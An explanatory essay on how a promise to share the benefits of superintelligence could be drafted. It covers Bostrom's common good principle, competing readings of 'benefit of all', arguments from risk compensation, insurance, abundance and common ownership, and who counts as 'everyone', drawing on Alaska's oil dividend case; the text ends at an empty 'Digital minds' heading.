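# Sharing superintelligence with everyone: universal benefit, windfall commitments and equal shares

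## What it means to develop superintelligence for everyone

The common good principle is a rule about who should gain from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under the principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and what they use it for should reflect moral ideals that most people hold in common. Several organisations have made similar promises, including OpenAI in its charter. Bostrom hoped that responsible people and firms would adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and that states would later write it into law and treaty. He accepted that the wording was vague and that someone would eventually have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements.

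Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003, before the book, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most capable people at almost everything, from original scientific work to good judgment and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it could only play chess. A corporation does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and does many things worse than a single person. A system that did qualify could take over research and invention, so its owners would stand to gain from almost every later technology.

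### Benefit and shared ideals

The principle's benefit requirement concerns who gains, while its ideals requirement concerns what people use superintelligence for and whose idea of the good they follow. A government could make every citizen rich but read all their letters, which would meet the benefit requirement while violating ideals that most people hold. In a note to the principle, Bostrom added that a developer may not substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community, and called for due consideration of animals and of any digital minds that come to exist.

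Bostrom did not mean the word "only" to rule out profit. A firm could keep its ordinary profits and still comply, for instance by promising in a windfall clause to give away the extraordinary ones.

The 2003 essay instead puts the sharing in the machine's own goals. Bostrom argued that designers should give a superintelligence philanthropic values, and that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a "significant share" of what it provides. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life, so the exact distribution would matter less than making sure that everyone got something. The essay also describes the obvious way to fail, which is to build a system that serves only its creators or whoever paid for it. The contrast with the book shows drafters that a company could keep a promise about how it shares its gains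 while breaking one about what it builds, or the reverse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers and others, repeat Bostrom's principle almost word for word and add that superintelligence should benefit humanity "rather than one state or organization". The list also includes a shared benefit principle, which says that AI in general should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". This is weaker than requiring benefit for all, because a company that offered a free model to everyone with internet access could claim with some justification that it had reached as many people as possible, even though some two billion people are not online.

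The wording of the shared benefit principle permits different readings, even among people who endorse it. Conn (2018) collected reactions to it in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. The psychologist Joshua Greene took it as telling whoever gets advanced AI first, before anyone knows who that will be, "It's not yours," which denies them exclusive ownership. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the wording implied consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how much good it produces overall, and worried that a consequentialist might accept severe harm to a small group if everyone else gained enough.

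### Four readings of "the benefit of all"

The phrase "for the benefit of all" can mean at least four things: that nobody ends up worse off, that the total gain is as large as possible, that everyone is guaranteed a minimum (a floor) however the rest is divided, or that everyone receives an equal share. The table gives the yearly incomes of three invented people, in thousands of dollars, today and in three possible futures. Ana owns part of an AI company, Ben works in an office in a rich country, and Cara farms a small plot in a poor one. The floor is 40.

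| | Today | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 2,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Ben | 40 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Cara | 2 | 2 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 142 | 2,032 | 1,000 | 270 |
| Nobody worse off? | | No | Yes | No |
| Largest total? | | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone at the floor? | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares? | | No | No | Yes |

A rule that nobody may end up worse off selects Future B, since Ben loses in Future A and Ana loses in Future C. The rule is modest, since a developer can satisfy it while giving other people nothing. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Mothers whom the family did not treat were no worse off than before, but they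 went on dying in births that forceps might have made safe. The rule also needs a baseline. If Ben's firm would have closed anyway, Future A may have done him no harm, in which case the rule would no longer exclude it.

Whoever wants the largest total must choose Future A, in which Ana takes everything and more. Few people would call this the benefit of all when it is stated so plainly, but public argument easily slips into the same reasoning. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes US hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Witnesses spoke of cures for cancer and answers to climate change, and they largely treated such benefits as a universal good without examining whether a small group might collect most of them.

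Futures B and C meet the guaranteed floor of 40, and Future A does not. If the floor were 2, Future A would pass too. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, a response to the 2017 list, similarly objects that the list's principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity could amount to subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI, alongside enormous wealth for others. A promised floor guarantees very little unless it comes with a figure or a way to calculate one.

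Universal benefit is a weaker requirement still: every person must receive some share of the gains, however small. One extra dollar a year for Cara would meet it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask for universal benefit as compensation for the risk that everyone bears, and separately for a floor "significantly above the zero level". They base their case for the floor on its cost. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings, 5% of its output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They argue that for a state that rich, the choice between giving 0.1% and giving 10% might matter little, but the choice between 0.1% and nothing would matter enormously.

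Someone who wants equal shares would choose Future C, which has the smallest total of the three and cuts Ana's income by a tenth. The smaller total is an assumption of the table; in a real economy, the effect of equality on the total would depend on how the sharing worked. The size of the economy matters just as much. If Future C paid each person 300 instead of 90, nobody would be worse off than today, everyone would be above the floor and the shares would still be equal. Only someone who cared only about the total would still prefer Future A.

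This partly supports Bostrom's idea that abundance makes haggling over shares less important. The idea works well for guaranteeing everyone a minimum, but less well for choosing between equal and unequal shares, as Bostrom conceded in *Superintelligence*. Many people care about their rank, and economic growth can't put everyone at the top. Wealth might also buy things it can't buy now. For example, a digital mind with a thousand times the computing power of another might enjoy a thousand times the subjective lifespan, whereas a billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire.

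Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind, defend a position that rules out Future A and leaves the rest open. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning a claim to goods or services they can actually enjoy rather than a merely formal opportunity. Their position allows some people to be owed more than others, as long as everyone is owed something significant, but it rejects claims to exclusive benefit. It does not settle how much each person should get or whether the shares should be equal.

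### Income, ownership and control

A promise to share can concern at least three things, which are income, ownership and control. Income is a flow of money or services. Ownership is title to whatever produces that flow, such as company stock, computers, land or, eventually, matter and energy in space. Control is a say in decisions, such as a vote, a veto, or authority over one's own life that nobody else can override.

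A person can have one without the others. Cara in Future B might receive her 40 as a grant from Ana's company, own nothing and have no vote on whether the grant continues. Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to think the difference would grow. Wages have always been spread more evenly than income from capital, so if machines replace most labour, more of the world's income will go to the people who own the machines. Automated policing and surveillance could also let a regime survive without public support, and such a regime would have less need to keep paying anyone.

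They add that most people want only a limited amount of power. Most would choose certain control of their own life rather than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although the expected number of lives is one in both cases. An arrangement that leaves everyone in charge of their own affairs therefore gives most people most of the power they want. Bostrom had noted in 2014 that a promise to share could be stated in terms of "influence on humanity's future" instead of money.

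The question of control also requires distinguishing fair outcomes from fair processes. An outcome is fair if it gives each person their due, however it came about, and a process is fair if it gives the people affected their due say, whatever they decide. Suppose a company built superintelligence in secret and then divided the proceeds equally among all living people. Many egalitarians would call the outcome fair, but nobody outside the company had any say in whether to run the risk or how to divide the proceeds. Conversely, a properly conducted worldwide vote in which a majority awarded itself everything would be a fair process with an unfair outcome.

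The company in this example lacks legitimacy, the standing that makes it permissible for a decision-maker to impose a decision on others. Generosity does not obviously supply it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to say how it is governed, and think people probably have both. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. A dividend, however large, would not count as public buy-in unless the public had agreed.

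### Why a mistaken division could be permanent

Societies usually divide things badly and then revise the division, as when parliaments amend tax rates or courts reopen settlements. Lock-in is the point at which an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change. *What is lock in*, a comparison of short definitions, includes a looser one, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time.

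According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), superintelligence makes this more likely in several ways. AI supporters of a regime could be built to stay loyal permanently, whereas human supporters can waver. Advanced AI might also let people or countries make irrevocable commitments of indefinite length. And a single world government, if one existed, would have no rivals, so its constitution could last extremely long.

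Even a small drafting error would then grow. Suppose a charter permanently fixes the floor at $40,000, which costs 5% of world output in the example above. After ten more doublings of the economy, with the same population and stable prices, the floor would cost 5% divided by 1,024, or about 0.005% of output. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence, so ten doublings might take a decade or less. A floor set as a percentage of output would avoid this problem, but it would fall whenever output did.

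Moral mistakes are harder to spot than mistakes in arithmetic. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that slavery had been legal and morally accepted in the American South only a century and a half earlier, and inferred that people today very likely have some seriously mistaken moral beliefs too. If slaveholders had permanently divided the world's wealth, the result would have been monstrous, but they would have thought it fair.

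A promise to share superintelligence is difficult to draft because it also has to hold. In *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's page on Bostrom's book, one commenter predicted that everybody would favour the common good principle until somebody pulled ahead, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share, especially with enemies. If that is right, the promise must be hard to escape. That would also make it hard to correct, so the drafter has to decide in advance which parts may change and who may change them.

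That decision comes late in a series. The drafter first needs reasons for giving everyone a share, since different reasons support shares of different sizes, and then has to say who "everyone" is. If a company is making the promise, the text must state what level of profit triggers it and how much the company then pays, and there must be some way to tell whether the promise binds the company. The drafter then has to decide whether people will receive an income or ownership of something that yields one. For the very long run, the drafter must also consider whether to divide the resources of space equally, and whether each person should have equal control as well as equal wealth. The next question is whether a fair division, even if the drafter gets all of this right, would make up for the fact that most people had no say in the decision to build superintelligence. Philosophy can inform the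 answer, as can experiments and surveys on how people respond to fair and unfair procedures. Only then can the drafter judge how much of the promise the arguments and evidence support.

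## Reasons for giving everyone a share, and how much each reason supports

Five main arguments support giving everyone a share of what superintelligence produces. People who bear a risk should get something for it. Nobody knows who will win the race to build it, so everyone could gain from agreeing to share as a kind of insurance. Sharing may cost the winner almost nothing. Nobody yet owns the resources of space. Rivals who will share the prize also have less reason to race for it. A drafter can accept all five arguments but should know which ones a promise rests on, because they cover different people and justify very different amounts.

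### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, she may die along with its builders, although she had no part in the project and never agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a proportionate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk of harm, especially where nobody could compensate for the harm itself because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt.

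This claim to a share comes from exposure to the danger, so everyone alive when the danger arises has it, rich or poor. It doesn't depend on anyone's profits. If superintelligence arrived safely but competition kept its makers' profits ordinary, everyone would still have carried the risk, but a company that had promised to share only extreme profits would pay them nothing.

A drafter who wants to define "commensurate" needs to estimate the risk and put a price on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) values the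 life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, a standard American figure that economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. At that price, a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million per person. A floor of $40,000 a year would take 25 years to add up to that amount.

Multiplying this way almost certainly gives too low a figure, because people don't treat one large risk of death as if it were many small ones. Jones models the choice with a standard measure of risk aversion. The higher the number, the less each extra dollar adds to a person's wellbeing. When the number is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the US average (about $40,000) and being dead counts as zero. A year of the average American's life is then worth 6, and a year with unlimited wealth is worth 7. Someone with these preferences would accept at most a one-in-seven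 chance of death, about 14%, in exchange for unlimited wealth. Ordinary economic growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the figure to about 7%. With risk aversion of 3, it falls to 2.6%.

If the risk is 10%, no sum of money would compensate a typical American with these preferences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports this with a separate model, in which a planner acting for society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy would grow, when risk aversion is above 1. The result depends on that condition. With risk aversion of exactly 1, Jones's planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer if each year of rapid growth carried a 1% risk, but would stop at once if the yearly risk were 2%.

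Poorer people have more to gain from money. By Jones's formula, someone living on half the US average would accept about a 14% risk of extinction for unlimited wealth, twice what the average American would accept. Setting payments at the minimum each person would accept would therefore give the poorest people the least. A flat payment avoids that and is well justified, since everyone faces the same probability of being killed by extinction. But this argument supports only equal compensation for the risk, and whatever remained after everyone was paid could still go to a single company.

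Extra years of life compensate people for a risk of death much better than money does, because the loss is also measured in years of life. In Jones's model, if AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth would rise from 7% to about 30%, or from 2.6% to about 27% with the higher risk aversion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a larger gain in lifespan. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

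That is a break-even point for life expectancy, but few people would take the bet. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He accounts for this by using a risk-aversion value of 0.26, which is typical in health research. Applying this value to the two lifespans lowers the break-even point only to about 93%. He also finds that the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch, and the young and comfortable least. He doesn't address who would receive the profits.

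The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If the girl never gets it and has 40 years left, like the average person, a 10% risk of extinction cuts her remaining life expectancy to 36 years, and she gets nothing in return. A promise justified by this argument should guarantee access to life-extending medicine as well as money.

Bostrom and colleagues caution that if innovators had to pay for every risk they imposed but could not charge for the benefits they spread, they might abandon projects that would do far more good than harm. This is a good reason not to demand compensation for every small experiment, but it is much weaker when the risk is that everyone dies.

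### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

The insurance argument appeals to self-interest. When Bostrom and colleagues wrote, nobody could be sure who would build superintelligence, or when or where. Most people would gain far more from their first million dollars than from their hundredth. They should therefore be willing to give up part of a possible fortune to avoid ending up with nothing, just as homeowners pay for fire insurance.

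Suppose ten blocs of countries are competing, each with one unit of resources and an equal chance of winning. The winner will have a million units and each loser will keep its one, unless they agree in advance to split the million so that each is certain to get 100,000. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The certain tenth is then worth ln(100,000), or 11.5. Winning everything is worth ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, but a one-in-ten chance of it is worth only 1.4. If value instead rose in direct proportion to resources (linear utility), the certain tenth would be worth 100,000 and the gamble 100,000.9, so a bloc would have almost no reason to prefer either.

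The case for insurance therefore depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable to a bloc as it gets more of them. The table shows the smallest guaranteed holding that a bloc should accept instead of the gamble.

| How the value of extra resources falls | Smallest acceptable holding, in units | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (linear) | 100,000 | 10% |
| Slowly (risk aversion 0.26, as for years of life) | 45,000 | 4.5% |
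| Faster (logarithmic) | 4 | 0.0004% |
| Faster still (risk aversion 2) | 1.1 | 0.0001% |

The second row matters if resources can buy time, as they do for the digital mind with extra computing power described earlier. Insurance would still be worth having, but a bloc would insist on nearly half of an equal share, whereas a bloc with logarithmic utility would accept as little as four units.

Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to supporting equality. If every bloc has the same odds of winning and each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last, an equal split gives each bloc the highest expected utility. But a modest guaranteed minimum achieves most of that gain. Suppose the winner promises each loser 0.1% of the prize, or 1,000 units, and keeps the other 99.1%. With logarithmic utility, each bloc's expected utility is then 7.6, compared with 1.4 with no sharing and 11.5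 with equal shares. Giving away less than 1% of the prize therefore achieves about three-fifths of the gain from equal shares, and with risk aversion of 2 it achieves 99.9%.

In practice, some blocs have better odds than others, and a bargain gets harder to reach as a leader emerges. With logarithmic utility, a bloc with a 50% chance of winning should settle for as little as 0.1% of the prize. A bloc with a 90% chance should hold out for at least a quarter, and any bloc whose chance is above five in six should refuse an equal share of one tenth. The best time to agree is therefore early, although *Superintelligence 28* points out that few people then think the matter important enough to negotiate about.

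The girl in the village has no chance of winning and no money for a premium, so a contract among the competitors would leave her out. To include her, Bostrom and colleagues would have to rely on the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people behind a "veil of ignorance" choose their society's rules without knowing who in it they will be. Someone who might turn out to be the girl would insure her. But the veil is imaginary, and a real government knows it isn't a villager in Azerbaijan, so self-interest gives it no reason to choose as if it might be. The argument for including people outside the race therefore has to be a moral one.

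### Abundance

The third argument is that sharing may come to require so little that refusing would be hard to excuse. Bostrom and colleagues call the minimum they want "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If a tiny fraction of total resources would satisfy some value, and the only serious objection is the resources this would use, someone should see that it is satisfied. Basic welfare for every person is their main example, but they also mention ethical ideals, artistic projects and help for animals.

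In their example, 5% of world output gives everyone an income of $40,000. Paying that to 7.6 billion people, the world's population in 2018, would cost $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6 quadrillion. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, was $81 trillion in 2017 at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. To reach $6 quadrillion, GWP would have to grow by a factor of about 75 on the first measure or about 50 on the second. The table uses the first measure and keeps the population fixed.

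| World output, compared with 2017 | Share of output needed to pay everyone $40,000 | What 5% of output would pay each person |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 375% | $530 |
| 10 times | 38% | $5,300 |
| 75 times | 5% | $40,000 |
| 1,000 times | 0.4% | $530,000 |

Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years. At that rate, the economy would reach the third row in about two centuries. If output per person doubled every year, it would take about six years. Until then, a promise of $40,000 is either very expensive or impossible to keep. A drafter could set the floor as a percentage of output until the economy reaches a stated size, and after that as the larger of that percentage and a fixed sum.

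The calculation shows that the floor would be affordable, but someone could afford it and still not care. With enough wealth, even someone who cares only a little about others will act generously, but someone who doesn't care at all won't. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who cares a great deal about cheap meat and very little about animals. Once the economy has grown enough, even this planner would restrict factory farming, because doing so would be such a small sacrifice. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never restrict it for their sake.

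One proposed safeguard is to spread influence among many actors with different values, so that somebody with resources cares about each need. Another is to make sure that anyone who becomes extremely powerful is at least a little generous. There is also an argument from moral uncertainty, which is that a ruler who thought there was even a small chance of owing something to the poor could settle the debt for almost nothing.

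Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing from a principle most people accept, that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice. For example, in 1959 Volvo let every carmaker use its engineer Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. A developer might object that building advanced AI costs far more than designing a seat belt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is still small compared with what sharing would achieve, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute size of the giver's sacrifice always matters. Money already spent on building the system is a weak excuse in any case, because the relevant cost is the cost of sharing, which is 5% of output in the third row of the table.

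They also offer an argument from human rights, which covers everyone who lacks essentials such as food, shelter, health care and education. It no longer applies once people have those things. But what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the age, so if AI made much better health and education possible, people could claim more as a matter of right. This is a reason to review any guaranteed minimum regularly instead of fixing it permanently.

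The case for a small floor also assumes that needs can be satisfied. With risk aversion of 2, doubling the average American's income raises the value of their life by about 8%. With the much lower risk aversion that Bostrom uses for years of life, doubling a lifespan raises its value by 67%. If resources can extend life, even a comfortable person on $40,000 is missing out on something valuable. They would still be far better off than without the floor, but the winner could no longer say that any larger share would make little difference to that person.

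### Who owns unclaimed resources

The first three arguments are reasons for the winner to give up some of what it owns, whereas under common ownership theories the winner doesn't own everything to begin with. These theories apply most naturally to the matter and energy of space, which nobody made and nobody yet possesses.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Applied to space, this condition, now called the Lockean proviso, would rule out a monopoly but allow very unequal holdings. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 10<sup>18</sup> stars are within reach, so a company that took a billion of them would leave nearly all of them for others. But claimants with self-replicating spacecraft could eventually take every star, and the last claims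 would violate the proviso by leaving nothing for latecomers.

How much the others could then demand depends on how one reads the condition. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick read it as requiring only that nobody end up worse off than if the resource had stayed unowned. Someone who would never have reached another star loses nothing when a company takes it, so on Nozick's reading the company might owe them little or nothing.

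Other arguments start from the idea that the natural world belongs to everyone. In 1797 Thomas Paine argued that landowners own their improvements but not the earth itself, so they owe the community a ground rent. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's view supports equal shares. He holds that every person has an equal right to natural resources, so anyone who takes more than an equal share must compensate others through a global fund. Mathias Risse's more modest view supports a floor, because he holds that humanity owns the earth in common but each co-owner can claim only an opportunity to meet basic needs from it.

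Even on Steiner's view, people have an equal claim to the raw resource, but not to what others make of it. Suppose a star system would bring in 100 and cost 20 in spacecraft and construction. If several companies could reach it, they would bid the price of the rights up towards 80, and dividing that money equally would give everyone a share of most of the value. If only one company could reach it, the price might be close to zero. A drafter who relies on this argument needs a rule for valuing resources that doesn't depend on having several bidders. The argument also gives little support for payments to people in the years before anyone earns anything from space.

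### Less reason to race

Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers racing to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and drop methods of control that make their systems slower or more expensive. If losing were less terrible, they would have less reason to take these risks. Everyone therefore has an interest in sharing, but this argument directly justifies giving a share only to those who might otherwise race.

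In the example of the ten blocs, the difference in utility between winning and losing is 13.8 if utility is logarithmic. If the winner must give each loser 0.1% of the prize, the difference falls to 6.9, so the motive to win is halved while the winner gives up less than 1% of the prize. Almost all of that effect comes from what the losers receive, because the payments barely reduce the winner's utility. Giving the same amount to people outside the race would therefore hardly change the competitors' behaviour. If utility is linear, the payments to the losers would reduce the motive by only about 1%, and the blocs would have to share nearly equally to remove most of it. The section on windfall commitments covers a formal model of such races.

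A government may also race because it fears that a rival would use superintelligence to dominate it, and a guaranteed income from that rival would do little to reassure it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has suggested he takes part in the race because superintelligence would be built even without him. Sharing the profits wouldn't change that belief. To calm a race driven by fear, the competitors would have to share control as well as income, or be able to check what the others were doing.

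Slowing a race has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Superintelligence 28* lists slower progress among the benefits of collaboration because it allows more time for thought. But Bostrom points out in a 2026 paper that about 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much safer the extra time makes the result.

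### Do the builders deserve more?

The obvious objection to giving everyone a share is that the people who build superintelligence have earned the rewards, because they took financial risks and did difficult work while most of the world did neither. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights lends some support to both sides. Article 27 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, but it also protects authors' material interests in their scientific work.

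Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer with what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI developers rely on centuries of earlier work, such as Leibniz's binary arithmetic and Boole's logic. They also rely on people working now, including teachers, miners, the taxpayers who fund research and everyone whose writing is in the training data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that anyone who draws so heavily on a joint effort owes the other contributors a fair return. Nozick had objected that people don't have to pay for benefits that simply fall on them, such as enjoying a neighbour's music. They reply that this doesn't apply to AI companies, which collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

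The argument from contribution is a good answer to a developer who claims everything, but it supports universal benefit less strongly. A farmer on a remote island may have contributed almost nothing to AI, and a newborn baby has contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so paying everyone is the best practical way to pay those who deserve it. They concede that a strictly universal claim may also have to rest on common ownership of natural resources. They accept too that those who contributed more can claim more, which favours the builders.

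How much more the builders deserve depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose superintelligence adds $50 trillion a year to world output, and the winning company finishes one year before its nearest rival would have. The company's work then gave the world one extra year of those gains, worth $50 trillion. That would justify an enormous reward, but not a permanent claim on later gains, which the world would have had anyway. The shorter the company's lead, the weaker its claim to have earned all the gains. A separate reason to reward developers is to keep them inventing, but the amount needed for that may be more or less than they deserve.

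Another argument from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh supports giving people much more than a floor. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. Many people think it unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own. This argument sets no cap on what people are owed, because it applies for as long as the unfairness lasts. Critics doubt that unfairness alone obliges anyone to correct it, particularly someone who didn't cause it.

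The argument does not justify paying everyone the same amount. Ana, Ben and Cara, the three people in the earlier example, have incomes of $100,000, $40,000 and $2,000. If an AI fund divided $158,000 equally among them, they would end up with about $153,000, $93,000 and $55,000. To give them equal incomes, the fund would have to pay Ana nothing, Ben $60,000 and Cara $98,000. A drafter who wants equality therefore has to choose between equal payments and equal incomes. Steiner's theory supports equal payments from the value of natural resources, while the argument from birth supports paying the most to those who started with the least.

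## Deciding who counts as everyone

A promise to share with everyone has no definite cost until the drafter decides who counts as "everyone". A fund of $10 trillion a year would pay about $29,000 to each person in the United States, but only about $1,200 to each of the world's 8.3 billion people. The drafter also has to choose between paying people and paying their governments, and between people alive now and people born later. Animals and digital minds (minds that run on computers) may also have a claim. Digital minds are the hardest case because they could copy themselves.

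### One country or the whole world

The argument from risk applies to everyone whom superintelligence might kill, whatever country they live in. A national scheme is easier to run, though, because a government can tax the companies on its territory and already keeps records of its citizens. It would also follow normal practice. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that states usually give more to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more.

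People often defend favoring humans over AIs by saying that they owe more to members of their own community. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an AI working as an administrator or personal assistant might be more closely tied to that community than a human stranger on the other side of the world. A promise to "members of our society" could therefore include the AI and exclude the stranger.

Including foreigners takes a smaller share of a country's output as the country gets richer. If the United States gave away 0.1% of its output, the figure Bostrom and colleagues mention, its economy would have to be about 10,000 times its present size to pay $40,000 a year to each of the eight billion people elsewhere. At 1%, it would have to be about 1,000 times its present size.

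A company that promises to benefit "the public" could pay only people in its home country and claim to have kept its promise. A promise to benefit "every human being, whatever their nationality or place of residence" rules that out and also covers stateless people.

### Paying people or paying their governments

Governments can buy things that individuals can't easily buy alone, such as hospitals and clean water, but they can also keep the money for themselves.

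Payments to governments also need a formula. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received an equal part of the $10 trillion, Tuvalu would get about $5 million per inhabitant and India about $35. Paying governments by population would fix this, but it would reward them for exaggerating their populations and leave out anyone they refused to count.

To pay people directly, the fund must verify that each claimant is real and hasn't already claimed. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) lists requirements for digital voting that also apply to payments. Taking part must not depend on wealth, education or owning a device, and people who have lost all their documents, or even their memory, must be able to recover their standing. The system must also stop Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many people. But the requirements limit participation to natural persons,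 so a drafter who adopted them would exclude digital minds, perhaps unintentionally.

A reasonable compromise is to give each person the legal claim and let governments deliver the money. If a government fails to deliver, its citizens can still demand their shares from the fund.

### People born later, and Alaska's dividend

Bostrom and colleagues would give a share to everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence or could be harmed by it. Someone born fifty years after a safe transition faced no danger from it, so they have no claim to a share based on risk, but they do have one under Steiner's theory of natural resources.

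Limiting the promise to people alive on a set date protects them from dilution. Without a limit, a payment of $1,200 would fall to $600 if the population doubled and the fund didn't grow. But if superintelligence cured ageing, those people might collect for centuries while neighbours born a day too late got nothing. Letting people bequeath their shares wouldn't solve this, because an only child would inherit two shares from two parents, while each of four siblings would inherit half a share.

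Alaska had a similar dispute, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). After oil made the state rich, its legislature decided in 1980 to pay every adult $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. A one-year resident would get $50, and someone who had lived there throughout would get $1,050. Even among people born in Alaska, someone born in 1962 would get $100 less than someone born in 1960. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

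Alaska argued that the plan encouraged people to stay, rewarded past contributions and promoted careful management of the fund. It said management would suffer under equal shares because residents who expected to share with a much larger future population would demand quick profits from risky investments. The justices rejected the plan by eight votes to one. They held that keeping residents and managing the fund well couldn't justify paying people for the 21 years before the law existed. They held that a state couldn't reward past contributions this way either, because the same reasoning would let it ration student loans or government jobs by length of residence and split citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". The majority also quoted a state legislator who said that Alaska couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

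Justice Brennan and three colleagues suspected that even a plan counting only future years would be unconstitutional. Justice O'Connor thought that a state could sometimes reward contributions, such as years of volunteer work, but objected that this plan disadvantaged people who moved to Alaska. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that early residents had borne unusual costs and hardship and that the legislature could rationally reward them. In *Schafer v. Vest*, Alaska's supreme court later applied the ruling to a bonus for older residents that required 25 years of residence and a home in Alaska before 1959.

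The constitutional clause behind the majority's decision restrains American states, not private companies, so an AI company could lawfully copy Alaska's scale. But years of residence are a poor measure of what someone contributed. Alaska's law also provided that if a court struck down any part of the dividend plan, the whole plan would fall, though the state went on to pay equal dividends. A drafter should instead provide that if a court rejects an exclusion, the excluded people join the scheme and payments continue.

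A commitment could pay a single sum to everyone alive at the transition, and then a yearly dividend to everyone alive in each year. This would respect both the argument from risk and the claims of later generations. The commitment should also cover children, whom the 1980 plan left out until they turned 18, and say who holds a child's money.

### Animals

Animals can suffer, and Bostrom and colleagues think a very rich civilisation could and should help them, including those in the wild. Political philosophers disagree about whether justice requires it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that Rawls's theory excludes animals because it bases membership on two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Others have tried to extend the theory to animals or argued for giving them a separate kind of political standing.

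Equal shares would suit animals badly in any case, because animals can't spend money. There may also be ten quintillion insects alive, so dividing even the $6 quadrillion economy of the earlier example among them would give each less than a tenth of a cent and leave nothing for humans. But a promise that covers only "humanity" would let a company fund human benefits by expanding factory farms. A separate clause could ban particular cruelties and reserve a fixed percentage for animal welfare.

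### Digital minds

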